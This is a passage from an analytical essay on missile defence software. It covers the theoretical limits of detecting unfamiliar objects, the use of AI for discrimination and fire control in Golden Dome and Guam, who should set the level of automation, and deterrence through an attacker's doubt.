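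The detector could examine more measurements, including ones the classifier ignores. But the more it examines, the more often a familiar object will look strange in some respect. If it checks 100 independent measurements and flags any object with at least one that is more than three standard deviations from its average, it will flag about 24 per cent of ordinary objects. Engineers can widen the limits to reduce these false alarms, but the detector will then miss some of the objects it was meant to find.

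*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li et al., 2025) identifies a more basic problem. Many detectors measure how uncertain the classifier is, or how unusual an object's features are to it. But a classifier that learned to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other, because it learned only what distinguishes the two. The paper reports that larger models and more data did not fix this. A program that has learned to separate known warheads from known decoys may likewise ignore the one property that would show an object to be neither.

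Detecting unfamiliar objects also has mathematical limits. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) asked whether a program could learn to detect unfamiliar objects from enough examples of familiar ones. They call detection learnable if the program's error approaches the lowest that its type of classifier could achieve as the number of examples grows. This must hold for every kind of unfamiliar object that the problem allows.

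Researchers have proved that if unfamiliar objects can be of any kind, detecting them cannot be learned except in trivial cases. Some unfamiliar objects may look just like familiar ones. The best label for such an object depends on how many unfamiliar objects look that way, and examples of familiar objects don't show how many do.

Even if the two kinds never look alike, detection is not learnable under fairly broad conditions, for example if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the classifier has limited flexibility. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the unfamiliar objects might lie in one of them. Fang and colleagues also proved that detection is learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite, the two kinds never look alike and the classifier is flexible enough. In a longer 2024 paper, the same group extended the theory to the measures commonly used to evaluate detectors,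 and again found some cases where detection is learnable and others where it is not.

The positive results show that detecting unfamiliar objects is sometimes possible. A missile defence has a finite number of possible inputs because digital sensors produce a finite number of values. But 400 measurements with 256 possible values each have about 10⁹⁶³ combinations, and a proof that the program would succeed with enough examples does not mean that enough are available. The assumption that unfamiliar objects never look like familiar ones is a bigger problem, because an enemy can make it false by putting a warhead inside a balloon. Assumptions about which unfamiliar objects can occur are also a threat model, even if they appear in a theorem.

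Even when the program flags an object correctly, it must still either fire at it or ignore it, so the problem of the default rule remains.

### What learning adds

Written rules fail against a new disguise too, and machine learning has several advantages over them.

Machine learning can cover the gaps between listed cases. Instead of writing a rule for each of the 1,023 combinations of ten countermeasures, engineers could train a program on the ten single countermeasures and the 45 pairs, then test it on combinations of three or more. If it did well, they would have some evidence that it could handle the other combinations of those ten, but no evidence that it could handle an eleventh countermeasure.

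Learning is also a good way to combine weak clues. A person would struggle to write a rule that correctly weighed the 36 weak measurements in the earlier example of disguised warheads, but a program can learn the weights from examples.

Engineers can make the program depend less on properties that are easy to change. If they train it on simulated warheads and decoys at every plausible temperature, it will learn to rely less on temperature, and a new coating will reduce its accuracy less. However, it will also make less use of temperature when the enemy has not disguised it. The choice between a specialised and a balanced design involves the same trade-off.

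Retraining a classifier may be faster than rewriting rules. When Patriot failed in 1991, engineers had to find the error in the time calculation before they could correct it. If a new decoy fools a learned classifier, engineers might need only labelled examples of the decoy and a few hours of computing to retrain it. But they may not know why the old version failed, so they cannot easily tell whether the new one has the same weakness in another form.

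The search programs that look for successful simulated attacks can also supply training examples. Each time a search finds an attack, engineers add it to the training data, retrain the classifier and search again. The experiments with Go suggest that repeating this process can stop many known attacks but still leave new ones to be found. However, an enemy that has to look harder for a weakness may run out of time or money, and it can't be sure that an attack that works against its own copy of the defence will work against the real one.

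### Artificial intelligence in Golden Dome and Guam

American officials have talked a lot about wanting AI in missile defence but have said little about how it would recognise warheads. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* reports that General Guetlein told a symposium in August 2026 that the Golden Dome programme was using AI primarily to combine data from many sensors, including commercial and some allied ones. He said that choosing the best weapon for each threat, completing the shot and assessing the damage also required "a bunch of artificial intelligence".

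These tasks depend on the enemy to different degrees. American engineers know where their own radars are, how accurate they are and how fast their interceptors fly, so they can produce good training data for passing tracks between systems or choosing an interceptor. They have much less information for discrimination, which means telling warheads from decoys. In *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America*, Guetlein (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in April that adversaries were adding decoys and other penetration aids. He also wrote that the technology for Golden Dome already existed and that the difficulty was integrating it. The statement does not mention AI or how the defence would handle discrimination.

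The Defense Innovation Unit is more candid, acknowledging in its request that existing tools struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects, follow emerging threats and keep threat models current. It asks for software that combines radar, satellite and intelligence data, delivers results within five seconds, or preferably two, and gives a confidence score with each alert. Such a score would be useful for objects like those in the training data but can be badly wrong for others, as the shrouded warhead shows. The request covers space and missile threats generally and does not name Golden Dome.

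Private companies are doing much of the work. DefenseScoop reports that nine vendors make up the consortium for Golden Dome's command and control, and GovConWire's *Anduril, Palantir Help Advance Golden Dome Software*, citing the Wall Street Journal, names Anduril and Palantir as members. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), Northrop Grumman has partnered with the AI firm Camgian, and BAE with Scale AI, to bring AI into missile defence.

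The defence of Guam, an American island in the western Pacific, is a trial for some of these ideas. Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025) reported that the Army expected its part of the island's defence system to be operational in about 2027 and wanted to apply the lessons to Golden Dome. The Army planned to begin by listing what the human operators do at each terminal. Major General Frank Lozano, who ran the Army's missile programmes, said that AI-enabled fire control would reduce the number of soldiers the system needed.

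In 2026 Lockheed Martin demonstrated a battle manager for Guam in an Army laboratory at Fort Bliss, Texas. According to ExecutiveBiz's summary of the company's account, the prototype combined live data from two of the island's systems, examined hundreds of tracks in a simulated attack, and used AI to recommend which weapons to fire. Lockheed says its staff connected the prototype to the laboratory's equipment within 24 hours and that the prototype met all the Army's criteria. The company also says the underlying software uses thousands of simulations to help choose shots.

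If these claims are accurate, they are better evidence that the parts work together than that the system could handle a novel attack. In ExecutiveBiz's report, Lockheed gives no error rate and does not mention decoys.

### Who decides when to automate

Defense Daily reports that Guetlein wants operators to be able to choose the amount of automation, "from none to fully automated". He later told an Air and Space Forces Association conference, on 14 September 2026, that the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, meaning that people approve its decisions. It could move towards more automation as the threat accelerated, he said.

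Others expect people to have a smaller role. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official, says the system must make decisions without human input (Sherman 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Dan Wald of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton told Defense One (2025) about a middle course in which people supervise the firing without actively controlling it. His firm has since won one of the contracts to develop space-based interceptors. According to the same Defense One article, officials had not explained what AI-enabled fire control would mean in practice.

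The case for automation is strong once a large attack is under way. If a defence has to fire 500 interceptors in the first minute, an operator approving each one would have 0.12 seconds per shot. People could approve a plan or a set of rules in advance, but they could not check every target.

Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support Golden Dome but argue that Guetlein has described a slider without saying who moves it. They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which shots the system should refuse to take on its own, and what happens if an adversary learns what moves the slider. These questions need answers, although Gopalaswamy and Dant have a commercial reason to stress the gap. They write from the point of view of the companies that hope to build Golden Dome, and they want the government to order this decision-making software as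 a separate component.

The proposed model is Israel's Home Front Command, which can send out a warning seconds after a radar detection without anyone approving it. It can do this because people wrote the rules in advance and have rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. The comparison is limited because a false warning sends people to a shelter for a while, whereas a false target in space may use up an interceptor that the defence needs a minute later. Golden Dome also has no record of thousands of real intercontinental attacks to rehearse against.

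A rule for moving the slider would need its own threat model. If the rule depends on the number of incoming warheads, the operators will probably take that number from the software. Disguising warheads as decoys would then also keep the system under slower human control. An enemy could also send many cheap objects to push the system into full automation before an attack that the classifier is known to handle badly.

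A person controlling each shot would not necessarily catch the classifier's mistakes, even if there were time. The operator would see the same scores as the program, and Parnas's question about whether any human can tell warheads from decoys applies to supervisors too. People can be more useful in judging whether an alarm makes sense. The officials who doubted the Thule warning in 1960 relied partly on news of Khrushchev's whereabouts, which no radar could have supplied. Such knowledge can help someone decide whether to arm the defence but is little help in choosing which of 100 balloons to shoot at.

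## How much confidence a defence needs

How well a defence has to cope with a novel attack depends on its purpose. Software that might fail completely would be useless for some purposes but acceptable for others, so Parnas's argument can refute one case for missile defence without refuting another.

### Three purposes

Reagan asked for a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all of 1,000 warheads, a defence can miss only about one warhead in 9,500, assuming misses are independent. By the 3/n rule, testers would need some 28,000 successful interceptions in a row to show this. A government that relied on this defence instead of retaliation would also have to know that no novel attack could get past it.

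The SDI office never adopted this goal in its strictest form. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the SDI office did not promise a leakproof shield against an unlimited Soviet attack and maintained that Reagan had not promised one either. It planned to deploy the defence in three phases, and only the last was supposed to eliminate the threat from ballistic missiles.

Stopping a few missiles from a small power is much easier. With five warheads, a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all requires the defence to stop each one about 98 per cent of the time. Interceptors that hit only 60 per cent of the time come close to this if the defence fires four at every warhead:

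> 1 − 0.4⁴ = 97.4%

The chance of stopping all five is then about 88 per cent. But if there is a one-in-four chance that the small power has a decoy that fools every interceptor, the chance of stopping all five falls to 66 per cent, and extra interceptors cannot raise it above 75 per cent. The defenders therefore need to know what one particular country has built, which is easier for intelligence agencies to establish than what any country might invent.

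The first phase of the SDI was meant to make Soviet planners less sure of the outcome of an attack. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this phase might destroy between a few and a modest fraction of the attacking warheads. For this purpose, what Soviet planners believe about the defence matters more than what the Americans know about it.

| Purpose | What someone must know or believe about a novel attack | Who |
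|---|---|---|
| Make nuclear missiles useless | Almost no warheads would get through, whatever the enemy has invented | The defending government |
| Stop a few missiles from a small power | This country has no countermeasure that defeats the interceptors | The defending government |
| Make an attacker unsure of success | The attack might fail | The attacker |

### The case for doubt

The argument that an enemy's doubt can deter an attack is probably the best reply to Parnas, because it accepts most of what he wrote. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that even if the Americans could not trust the system, the Soviet Union could not be certain that it would fail.

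An attacker trying to destroy the American missile force on the ground has to succeed against hundreds of targets at the first attempt, since any surviving missiles can be used in retaliation. Its planners cannot rehearse against the real defence. They may know roughly where the radars are, but not the software's thresholds or how it handles objects it can't identify. Their decoys may fail to open, or may look wrong to a sensor they know little about. The side that starts the war needs to be confident, rather than the defender, but its planners have little more evidence than the defenders do.

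The defenders can add to an attacker's doubt by hiding which targets they will protect. If they have enough interceptors to protect 100 of 500 missile silos, an attacker who doesn't know which 100 must aim extra warheads at all 500 or accept that many silos will survive. The Office of Technology Assessment thought even a first-phase system might leave the Soviet Union unsure that it could destroy certain sets of hardened or mobile targets, and that concealment would make this more likely.

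The Eastport Study Group noted that countermeasures such as fast-burning rockets and decoys would leave Soviet missiles with less room for warheads, so a defence might do some good merely by forcing the enemy to prepare for it.

If this reasoning is right, the defenders can tolerate an incomplete specification. Its gaps do no harm as long as the attacker does not find them, or finds them but is not confident enough that they are real to start a war.

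### What it costs to remove the doubt

An attacker can reduce its doubt by sending more warheads. Imagine planners who want a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 500 targets, where one warhead is enough if it arrives. They think there is an even chance that the defence will fail completely. Otherwise, they expect it to stop each warhead with probability ½. If they send n warheads at a target, the chance that at least one arrives is

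> 1 − ½ × (½)ⁿ

One warhead per target gives the planners 75 per cent confidence, two give 88 and three give 94. They therefore need three per target, or 1,500 in all, compared with 500 if there were no defence. If they can't afford the extra 1,000, the defence has deterred them, though nobody has learned whether it can stop warheads. If they can, they are as confident as before, and if war comes and the defence fails, 1,500 warheads will arrive instead of 500.

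The result depends on which side can add to its forces more cheaply. The SDI office accepted this as a test. The "Nitze criteria", named after Reagan's arms-control adviser Paul Nitze, required a defence to survive attack and to maintain its performance more easily than the enemy could develop countermeasures. But nobody can work out the cost of defeating a defence without knowing the cheapest countermeasure, and the attacker may be the only one who has thought of it.

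The attacker also moves second. It can watch the tests, study the interceptors for years and attack only if it finds a method it trusts. The Office of Technology Assessment noted an exception to its own argument about doubt, because the Soviet Union might be highly confident of a secret countermeasure, such as a bug that a saboteur had planted in the software. The defenders, unaware of the bug, would still believe that the attacker was in doubt. Relying on the enemy's doubt therefore means relying on an assumption that the enemy can secretly make false.

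The office also listed reasons to think a first-phase defence would add little to deterrence. The prospect of nuclear retaliation was already terrifying, and Soviet planners already had to allow for missiles that malfunctioned. Moving American missiles around might complicate an attack more cheaply. And if the Soviet Union built a similar defence, American planners would have the same doubts about their own retaliation.

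Doubt is most effective at deterring an attacker who needs hundreds of warheads to get through. A government that only wants to threaten one city needs just one, and a dictator who expects to lose power anyway may accept poor odds.

### How opponents have responded

Planners on opposite sides can draw different conclusions from the same evidence because each guards against the mistake that would hurt their own country most. An American planner who sees 12 hits in about 20 tests may conclude that the homeland defence is too unreliable to replace any nuclear missiles. A Chinese planner may conclude from the same record that the defence sometimes works and will probably improve, so China needs more missiles.

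Britain's response to the defence around Moscow shows how expensive such caution can be. A treaty limited that defence to 100 interceptors, and nobody outside the Soviet Union could be sure how well they worked. Britain nevertheless developed Chevaline, a project to get its submarine missiles past them. In January 1980 the government told Parliament that the cost was about £1 billion. Each missile gave up one of its three warheads to make room for decoys and other equipment. The Soviet defence therefore reduced the number of British warheads, as one would expect from the Eastport argument about payload, but it also led Britain to build a force designed specifically to defeat it.

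The Soviet reaction to the SDI gives less support to the case for doubt. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, found from official Soviet documents that the Soviet Union soon saw ways to avoid a technological race with the SDI, and concentrated on advanced missiles and anti-satellite weapons. The programme did not dissuade the Soviet Union from investing in ballistic missiles, and made arms-control negotiations harder.

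In March 2018, President Putin presented several new weapons as a response to American missile defence. They included a heavy missile, a hypersonic glider and a nuclear-armed underwater drone, which a missile defence could not try to intercept. The United States said its homeland interceptors were meant to stop missiles from countries like North Korea. In May 2025, Russia and China called Golden Dome deeply destabilising in a joint statement.

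Such statements are weak evidence of what the two governments believe, since both would have reason to object to an American defence even if they expected it to fail. Russia also had other reasons to modernise its forces. Spending on countermeasures is better evidence, but it shows only that countries take the possibility of an effective defence seriously.

An adversary's concern about a limited American defence is easier to understand if the adversary fears an American first strike. A country with 300 missiles might expect to lose 270 of them before it could fire. A defence that would fail against 300 missiles might stop most of the remaining 30, so a defence that Americans call limited could look nearly complete to that country. The country can respond by building more missiles or by planning to fire them sooner, and planning to fire sooner increases the danger from a false alarm.

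The Office of Technology Assessment saw further risks in a space-based defence. An opponent who expected it to work might attack the satellites before the United States had finished deploying them. If both countries had weapons in orbit, each might fear that the other would gain a decisive advantage by shooting first.

### When leaders believe in the shield

Unfounded confidence can make a country less safe than it would be without a defence. Take a government that will risk a confrontation only if it puts the chance of losing a city at 1 per cent or less. Without a defence, it avoids any crisis in which the chance of an enemy launch exceeds 1 per cent. Once it believes that it can stop 90 per cent of launches, it will accept a 10 per cent chance of one. If the defence really stops only 20 per cent, the chance of losing a city is

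> 0.10 × 0.80 = 8%

This is eight times the risk the government thought it was taking. Even if the defence works as well as the government believes, the risk is still 1 per cent and the country's cities are no safer, because the government has used the whole benefit to act more boldly. Being able to do so may be worth a lot to a country facing nuclear blackmail.

Real leaders do not calculate so neatly, and a frightened president might avoid a crisis whatever advisers said about interceptors. But exaggerated confidence does reach presidents. In October 2017, during a confrontation with North Korea, President Trump said in a television interview that American missiles could knock out an incoming missile 97 per cent of the time. The homeland system had hit its target in 10 of 18 tests. Four independent shots, each with a 60 per cent chance of hitting, would have about a 97 per cent chance of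 scoring at least one hit, so the figure may have come from such a calculation. Nobody has shown that it influenced his decisions, and the confrontation led to talks the following year.

Success in smaller wars can encourage the same mistake. Lieutenant General Heath Collins, director of the Missile Defense Agency, told a House subcommittee that American, Israeli and partner forces had defeated Iran's missile attacks up to spring 2026 (Collins 2026). He said the agency's analysis gave commanders confidence that their systems performed as designed, but he expected the spread of missiles to produce "diverse unanticipated missile threats".

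The most dangerous combination is probably a defender who believes the shield works and an attacker who believes it doesn't. The defender then takes more risks, and the attacker is no more reluctant to fire. Deterrence through doubt has its best chance when the defender privately distrusts the shield and the attacker worries that it might work. That combination is hard to maintain on purpose, because officials who want money for a defence have to persuade their own Congress as well as the enemy.

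### What officials want from Golden Dome

Official descriptions of Golden Dome have included all three purposes. Trump's order of January 2025, published in the Federal Register as *The Iron Dome for America* (2025), makes it American policy to deter "any foreign aerial attack on the Homeland" and to defend citizens and critical infrastructure against it. The order calls for plans to stop ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from both large and small adversaries. Read literally, this comes close to Reagan's goal. But the order also commits the country to guaranteeing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which would hardly matter if the shield could stop every missile. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs the Building of the Iron Dome* (2025) says this ability will deter adversaries. That fits the aim of creating doubt, since an attacker who cannot be sure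 of destroying the American forces must expect retaliation.

According to the transcript in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2025), Trump said on 20 May 2025 that Golden Dome would complete Reagan's job by "forever ending the missile threat to the American homeland". He put its success rate very close to 100 per cent and expected it to be fully operational before the end of his term.

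In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, concluded much more modestly that the defence would be far more capable than today's, but that Russia or China could overwhelm it with a full-scale attack. The Pentagon had released few details, so the office assessed a system of its own design that fit the order. It estimated the cost at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* reports that the system's 7,800 interceptors in orbit could engage only ten targets at once.

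The CBO said the strategic effects were unclear because they depended on how an adversary perceived the defence and responded, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). Regional powers might build more long-range missiles or better countermeasures. Defence Industry Europe's *Congressional Budget Office estimates Golden Dome missile defense system could cost* quotes the CBO as saying that the defence might deter or defeat a small raid by Russia or China. It might instead prompt them to send a larger one.

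An attacker's doubt about whether a strike will succeed may be most useful in deterring small raids. Tom Karako, a missile-defence specialist at CSIS, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that an enemy could now attack the United States with conventional guided weapons and achieve a similar strategic effect to a nuclear strike without necessarily triggering nuclear retaliation. Golden Dome is partly meant to defeat such an attack. Because the threat of retaliation is less convincing in these cases, a defence that might work adds more to deterrence. A failure would also have less severe consequences, and engineers might have time to correct the software before the next raid.

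General Guetlein narrowed the programme's immediate aims on 17 September 2026. The first stage, due by 2028, would defend against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack" with mostly existing equipment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The second stage, due by 2035, would add directed-energy weapons and other new technology. The association said this was the first time a Pentagon official had publicly explained how the programme would realistically carry out Trump's order.

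A defence against a small hostile state has to work, so the Pentagon needs good evidence about that state's countermeasures. A defence against decapitation may only need to make the attacker doubt that the strike would succeed, because an attacker who fails to kill the leaders quickly can expect them to order retaliation. Russia could aim more warheads at Washington to make up for the defence, although a larger attack might be harder to disguise and might give the leaders more reason to respond. El Cronista quotes Guetlein as saying that the first stage would "deter" both kinds of attack, a more cautious claim than Trump's promise to end the missile threat.

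The first stage will probably lack interceptors in orbit. ExecutiveGov reports that the Space Force plans the interceptors' final test, against a missile in flight, for 2029 and could start buying them in 2030. In October 2026, military planners were still working out how to operate Golden Dome. Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026) quotes Colonel Kevin Stonerook, deputy commander of the task force preparing for it, as saying there was "a lot we still have to figure out".

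The following month, the programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said that its command-and-control system had been through several tests and "passed with flying colors". DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) notes that details of those tests are hard to find. The Pentagon has also refused to brief the CBO on the design. Secrecy makes sense if the aim is to keep Russia and China guessing, but a president deciding whether to defy a North Korean threat needs the actual test results, including which countermeasures the testers left out.
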